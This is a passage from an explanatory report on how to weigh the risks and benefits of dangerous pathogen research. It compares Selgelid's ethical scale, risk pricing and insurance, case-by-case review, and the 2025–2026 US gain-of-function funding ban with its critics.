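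Funders can reduce the imbalance. In the example, sharing the vaccines evenly would save 2,520 people outside the rich countries instead of 600, and the project would then benefit both groups. Selgelid also calls for help for the most vulnerable countries and compensation for victims. Compensation can support the families of people who die, but it can't benefit the dead themselves, so it is a weaker remedy than preventing the accident or sharing the vaccine.

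### Selgelid's scale

Selgelid doubts that any formula could combine all these considerations. He proposes judging a study by eight features, each of which is a matter of degree.

| Feature | A study is more acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | It addresses an important public health question |
| Proportionality | It is likely to answer the question and do more good than harm |
| Minimisation of risks | No safer research would do as much good, and the laboratory takes reasonable precautions |
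| Manageability of risks | People could control the consequences if something went wrong |
| Justice | The people at risk share the benefits, and victims receive compensation |
| Good governance | The decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk |
| Evidence | Good evidence supports the claims about risks, benefits and public values |
| International outlook | Other countries accept the research and take part in the decision |

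Studies that do well on all eight are at the acceptable end of the scale, those that do badly on all eight are at the unacceptable end, and most would fall somewhere between. Developing mice in which scientists could test MERS drugs would probably rank fairly high, because the question was important and there were few alternatives. Making a bird flu virus more transmissible would rank lower on manageability, because an escaped strain could be very hard to contain, and critics would also rank it low on proportionality.

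The scale differs from NSABB's recommendations, which also had eight principles but required the riskiest projects to satisfy every one. Selgelid argues that strict requirements are often too vague to apply. Reviewers might agree that one study's risks are easier to manage than another's without agreeing on whether either is "manageable". Strict requirements can also rule out too much, because an exceptional benefit might justify a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable.

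Selgelid gives no weights for the eight features, so two reviewers could score a study identically and still disagree about whether to fund it. A persuasive account of the research's importance might also make up for a serious injustice, which is the kind of trade that the consent requirement exists to prevent. Some features overlap. A safer laboratory improves a study's scores on both minimisation and proportionality, so a reviewer who added up the scores would count the same improvement twice.

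Selgelid would leave the hardest choices, including how much risk aversion to apply, to democratic deliberation. He suggests that a community's agreement might substitute for individual consent, which nobody can obtain. This is more defensible than leaving the choice to the scientists who want to do the work, but American voters can't consent for people in Indonesia or Nigeria, so the framework includes the views of other countries, though it gives them no veto. The funder still has to decide how low on the framework's scale a study can fall and still be funded.

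## Turning estimates into prices, reviews and bans

If a year of research causes 2,000 expected deaths, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the research costs the public $20 billion, none of which the laboratory pays. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision, and they expect decision-makers to take too much risk when others bear it.

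A government can charge laboratories for the risk their experiments create, have reviewers judge each proposal, or ban funding for a whole category of experiments. The United States relied mainly on review from 2017 and chose a funding ban in 2026. All three approaches need some estimate of risk, but a bad estimate does different harm under each.

### Adding the risk to the cost of a grant

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) propose in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that an independent assessor estimate a project's expected harm in money and add it to the cost of the grant. Reviewers would then choose the proposals that offer the most for their cost, as they already do, without anyone having to put a number on the benefits.

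Their reason is that accident risks are easier to estimate than benefits, and that grant reviewers are used to comparing vague benefits but not small chances of catastrophe.

To convert deaths into money, the assessor would use the *value of a statistical life*, which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The charge is then:

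**charge = expected deaths × value of a statistical life**

The table applies an illustrative value of $10 million to accident estimates from earlier sections.

| Accident estimate | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Charge per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, with 20 million deaths per pandemic | 0.0006 | $6,000 |
| Klotz in 2015 | 16.4 | $164 million |
| Fouchier, corrected for possible error | 20 | $200 million |
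| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest | 2,000 | $20 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, highest | 1.6 million | $16 trillion |

For a laboratory that spends $5 million a year, a $6,000 charge would be barely noticeable, while a $20 billion charge would be 4,000 times its budget and work as a ban. Pricing therefore doesn't settle the dispute about accident risk, and it is most useful for the estimates in the middle of the table. A $200 million charge would raise the cost of the laboratory's work to $205 million, as much as 41 ordinary projects of the same size. Reviewers could then ask whether the work is worth more than all 41 combined, a hard question but one they could answer without forecasting how many lives any of the projects would save.

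People in poor countries can pay less to reduce their risks, so an assessor who used local values of a statistical life would set a lower charge for the same number of deaths there. Using one value for everyone avoids treating some deaths as cheaper than others.

Charging the full expected harm can also be too strict if research budgets are too small. Suppose ordinary research does $5 of good per dollar. A risky project costs $5 million, does $100 million of good and causes $20 million of expected harm, so its good exceeds its expected harm by $80 million. Spending the $5 million on ordinary research would do only $25 million of good. But the charge raises the risky project's cost to $25 million, and reviewers would reject it because $25 million of ordinary research would do $125 million of good, even though the risky project is the better use of the $5 million actually spent.

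The problem is that society loses five dollars for every dollar taken from the research budget, but only one for every dollar of harm. In this example, a charge of $4 million would lead to the right decision. Farquhar and colleagues suggest raising research budgets to cover the charges. That would protect the total amount of research, but it wouldn't fix this comparison unless budgets grew until an extra dollar of research produced only a dollar of benefit. If Clancy is right that science returns many times its cost, the error could be large.

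### Insurance and its limits

Laboratories now seldom pay for the harm they cause. In 2007, poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British site with animal-disease laboratories, led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

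One way to collect the charge is compulsory insurance. A laboratory would be liable for damage from its accidents even without negligence, and it would have to buy insurance as part of the grant. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), the working paper behind the proposal, explains that liability alone isn't enough because many universities insure themselves and none can lose more than it owns.

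Suppose a university has assets of $5 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 20 million people. At $10 million per death, the pandemic would cause a loss of $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, so the expected loss is $20 billion a year. But the university can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof".

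Insurers have more money, but none could pay $200 trillion either. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore let the government cap the liability. With a cap of $10 billion, the expected payout in this example is $1 million a year, which is one twenty-thousandth of the expected harm.

A cap also weakens the incentive to choose a less deadly virus. At $10 million per death, 1,000 deaths are enough to reach a $10 billion cap, so a virus that would kill 1,000 people would cost as much to insure as one that would kill 20 million, if the two were equally likely to escape and spread. With capped insurance, a laboratory would save money by preventing accidents but hardly any by making the worst accidents less deadly, even though those accidents account for most of the expected deaths. Farquhar and colleagues think a high enough cap would still encourage caution, but they accept that regulators would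 have to manage the most extreme risks.

American nuclear power offers a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made private operators strictly liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. Under the latest version, operators also share more than $10 billion of costs beyond what their individual insurers cover, but they don't have to set the money aside beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds might be safer, in which investors put up the money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens.

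Insurers would have good reasons to estimate the risk carefully. They lose money if they charge too little, and they know the company offering the lowest premium may be the one that has underestimated the risk most. They could also offer discounts for better equipment, which would reward engineers for inventing it. But with only a few dozen laboratories to insure, they might not recover the cost of building a risk model, so a government might have to subsidise one.

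Alternatively, the state could impose a charge, with a public body estimating the risk and collecting the money, so no willing insurers would be needed. The charge could also cover deliberate misuse, where a court might never establish which laboratory's findings an attacker had used. But officials have no profit at stake and may face political pressure to set the charge too high or too low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave open who should receive the money, given that most of the people at risk live in other countries.

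A government could combine the two by requiring insurance up to the cap and charging for the rest. In the example, though, insurance would account for $1 million of the price and the state charge for $19.999 billion, so the official estimate would still determine almost all of it.

### The incentive to hide accidents

A laboratory that pays more after an accident has a reason not to report one. If a report would add $1 million to its costs, and inspectors would discover only 5 percent of hidden accidents, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $20 million before reporting is cheaper. Even a penalty that large won't help if the staff haven't noticed the accident.

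Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise a laboratory's premium after it reports an accident, or leaving recent accidents out of the official estimate. Either would protect reporting but ignore some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless. A compromise would be to pool the reports, so that an accident raises the estimate slightly for all similar laboratories, and no more for the one that reported it.

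Reporting rules may become stricter. NIH's current biosafety guidelines require institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to report significant accidents within 30 days and some exposures immediately. The draft policy that NIH (2026) summarised in August would also cover natural agents that cause human disease, and would require institutions to report any potential laboratory-acquired infection and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. NIH accepted comments on the draft until 19 October. These reports would improve every kind of estimate, even if no one used the estimates to set prices.

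### Reviewing proposals one at a time

Case-by-case review requires someone to estimate the risk and benefit of each project. The people who know most about an experiment are usually those who want to do it, and their institution and funder often want it done too.

The 2017 US procedure only partly separated these roles. An agency considering funding a proposal, such as NIH, first decided whether the work might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, a committee at its parent department, Health and Human Services, reviewed the proposal and advised the agency, which made the final decision. The committee therefore reviewed only the proposals that the funding agency referred to it.

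GAO found that the department's reviewers generally assessed the dangers of the pathogen and the experiment, and then whether the proposed precautions were adequate. An agency could refuse funding if they weren't. This is a sensible way to find a project's weak points, but it is closer to a safety inspection than to a comparison of expected deaths with expected lives saved. Because some key information was unpublished, outsiders couldn't learn from past decisions how much risk the department would accept for a given benefit.

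Reviewers also never saw some of the work. In 2022 a coronavirus study at Boston University caused an outcry, and university officials said it fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Journals offered little protection at publication. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals in which none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds.

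The 2024 policy would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The departmental committee would have had to approve projects in the riskiest category before the funding institute could decide on them, according to COGR, an association of research universities. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would learn so little about the projects (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024). The policy never took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

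Robert Redfield, a former director of the CDC, and Moffit argue in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (2026) that an independent commission, not NIH, should have the final say on risky grants.

Independence would remove one bias but might make commissioners too cautious, since they will be blamed for approving a project that starts a pandemic, but hardly anyone will blame them for blocking one that would have led to a vaccine. Still, a single commission can reduce the chance of a wrong approval, whatever its members' motives. If five funders each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, and its leader can apply to all five, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 percent. With one reviewer for the whole government, the chance stays at 10 percent.

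### The 2025 order

The executive order of May 2025 replaced case-by-case judgments with a suspension of all dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. According to an NIH notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, the agency would end support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Everyone with an NIH grant had to check whether their own work met the definition.

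A dispute soon followed over who should apply that definition. NIH's leadership asked its infectious-disease institute to list every project that might qualify. The institute's staff made a list, then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called that judgment inappropriate and said its principal deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

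Both sides had a case. The staff understood the experiments best, but they worked for the institute that had funded them, and the order left the final decision to a later policy. Waiting for that policy also stopped projects with little or no pandemic risk. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) complained on behalf of 40 organisations that the government had suspended dozens of grants, including work long considered essential to public health. Critics of gain-of-function research were also unhappy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new restrictions had passed and cited signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

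### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The policy dated 20 July 2026, which the government released on 28 July, bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses;
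2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to at least one important area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example the U.S. Government gives is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which is far less severe than a pandemic that kills millions.

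The second condition does the most to narrow the ban, because countless harmless experiments meet the first. It describes how bad an outcome could be but gives no probability. Elsewhere, the policy defines "has the potential" to mean that experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. If officials apply that standard to accidents, the ban covers almost nothing, since even Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. If "could" means any conceivable chance, the ban covers much of ordinary microbiology and resembles the strong precautionary principle.

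A project that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but isn't expected to, counts as "potential DGOF". An agency can fund it only after a single independent body has reviewed it.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF | Allowed only after independent review |
| In a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
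| Other risky work in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the institution's oversight |

The lead scientist still makes the first judgment and must sign it. If the work might qualify, the scientist and a committee of at least five people at the institution write a risk-benefit analysis. A fuller analysis follows if an agency wants to fund the project. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, but the agency still decides. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and it can audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders said the rules didn't apply.

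If work unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, the scientist must stop the work and report the result within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

### Where benefits still count

The purpose of the independent review is to make sure that a project doesn't meet the definition of DGOF, if necessary by changing the experiments. An expected-value calculation should be irrelevant for projects that do meet it, so researchers shouldn't be able to win approval for one by showing that it would save more people than it killed.

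However, under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh the potential benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its potential harm to society. The rule is therefore partly circular, because officials may have to weigh a project's benefits to decide whether it belongs to a category in which benefits no longer matter.

The MERS experiments in mice are hard to classify. They adapted the virus to a new host, which is the fifth outcome on the list, but they also helped to test a treatment. Officials could prohibit the project, send it for review or leave it alone, depending on how much weight they give the footnote.

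An agency can also request a faster, 30-day review if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the research either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The policy doesn't expressly lift the ban in these cases, which could be a problem if a new virus spread and the most useful experiment fell under one of the seven headings.

### Deadlines and paused projects

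Agencies had 90 days to create the independent body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions and publish lists of foreign entities of concern. Institutions had 180 days to set up their own committees. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines are 18 October, 17 November and 16 January 2027. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in Science, gives 26 October for the independent body, 90 days after the policy's release.

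News coverage up to early December 2026 included no announcement of the body, the guidance or the lists, although agencies may have made progress without publicising it. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review system exist, so any delay prolongs it.

According to the Science article, 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 remained on hold, and NIH had since paused at least several more. About half of the 40 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. By the formula for expected deaths, most such work has a negligible chance of starting a pandemic, though an experiment that made tuberculosis resistant to treatment would need closer review.

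These projects are evidence that the category is too broad, or at least that officials have applied it too broadly. They don't show what the finished policy will prohibit, because the independent body might release most of them. But even if every project eventually resumes, a pause of more than a year delays research on tuberculosis, which already kills more than a million people a year.

### Supporters and critics

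In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) welcomed the first explicit federal prohibition on this research, along with stronger enforcement and more independent assessment. He also argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work.

Bhattacharya's case for a ban, rather than stricter review, depends on a low estimate of the benefits. When the president signed the 2025 order, he said that the research "does not protect us from pandemics", and that the public could now refuse the risk. If Bhattacharya is right about the benefits, even a tiny accident risk is too much, and reviewers have no benefit to weigh against it. The evidence supports him better on attempts to make bird influenza more transmissible than on the whole range of work that the seven outcomes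 could cover.

ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but says the definitions are broad, the line between DGOF and potential DGOF is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Better facilities would reduce the accident risk of any project that continued, but they can't justify a project that has a safer substitute.

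Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He was less sure about the policy that followed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy's purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

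Gronvall's point about prediction is more persuasive than her claim about motives. A scientist who may lose five years of funding for misjudging a vague boundary has good reason to stay well away from it, so some projects that no official would have prohibited will also stop.

### When a fixed rule does better

Farquhar and colleagues object to fixed rules about techniques because more important research can justify more risk. This objection would be decisive if reviewers could reliably tell which projects were worth the risk. When they can't, a rule that ignores differences between projects may save more lives than case-by-case review.

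In an example with invented numbers, one category contains 100 proposals. Ten are useful and would each save 3,000 more people than they killed. The other 90 are harmful and would each kill 1,000 more people than they saved. Reviewers recognise eight of the useful projects but also approve some of the harmful ones by mistake.

| Policy | Useful projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Net lives saved |
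|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 10 | 90 | −60,000 |
| Ban everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review that approves 20% of harmful projects | 8 | 18 | 6,000 |
| Review that approves 30% of harmful projects | 8 | 27 | −3,000 |
| Perfect review | 10 | 0 | 30,000 |

The ban does better than review once reviewers approve more than about 27 percent of the harmful projects. An error rate that high is easy to believe, because published accident estimates differ by factors of thousands.

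A single very dangerous project can also change the result. If one of the 90 projects would kill 100,000 more people than it saved, and reviewers have a 20 percent chance of approving it, the third row falls from a gain of 6,000 lives to a loss of 13,800. The heavy tail of possible death tolls is therefore one of the better arguments for a rule.

The share of useful projects matters just as much. If 50 of the 100 were useful, even the worse of the two reviews would save 105,000 lives compared with a ban. So a ban suits a narrow category in which almost every project is harmful, reviewers often err and the worst mistakes do enormous harm. Increasing the transmissibility of a highly lethal influenza virus is a plausible example. A ban on research into any agent that might contribute to a surge in hospital admissions would be too broad, because it would stop too much useful work.

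Rules also save time and argument, but only if they stay the same and people can tell in advance what they forbid. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* criticizes the 2025 order for wasting hundreds of hours that biosafety officers and scientists had spent preparing for the 2024 policy. The 2026 policy further reduces these savings because its main condition is a matter of judgment. Institutions still have to argue about each project, and they can now lose their funding if they make a mistake.

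A rule can also stop work whose value becomes clear only later. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, critics said that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later reported that the work had been useful, and Farquhar and colleagues think it may have helped in managing the 2009 pandemic. Re-creating an extinct virus is now on the prohibited list. One success doesn't prove that the original risk was worth taking, but an assessment of a ban should include the benefits lost in cases like this.

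### Dangerous work outside the rule

The seven outcomes describe changes to an agent, so a laboratory that grows an old pandemic strain from its freezer without altering it may fall outside the ban, even if the strain is more dangerous than many modified viruses. A price based on expected deaths would apply to work with unaltered strains and modified viruses alike. The policy also exempts purely computational work, which is sensible with respect to accident risk.

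Privately funded research is a larger gap. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must report its privately funded DGOF work each year, but the funding ban doesn't cover that work. Institutions with no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures and warned that not doing so may affect future funding. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. Compulsory insurance wouldn't have this gap, because a law could require it of every laboratory, however it is funded.

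Some banned work may move to other countries. Suppose a project would cause 2,000 expected deaths in an American laboratory and 6,000 in a less careful one abroad. Counting only accidents, an American ban would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the project moving there were below one in three. More generally, if the new laboratory is *k* times as dangerous, the chance of moving has to be below 1 in *k*. A charge high enough to make a laboratory give up the work could also push it abroad.

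Farquhar and colleagues doubt that much research would move abroad, because many scientists want to stay at leading laboratories. They suggest that journals could ask for proof of insurance before publishing certain papers, which would reach scientists in countries that don't require it. The 2026 policy restricts federal money for work abroad, but it can't stop a foreign government from paying for the same experiment. The paused American projects might eventually provide some evidence of how much research moves, if someone records which ones end, which continue with private money and which reappear in another country.
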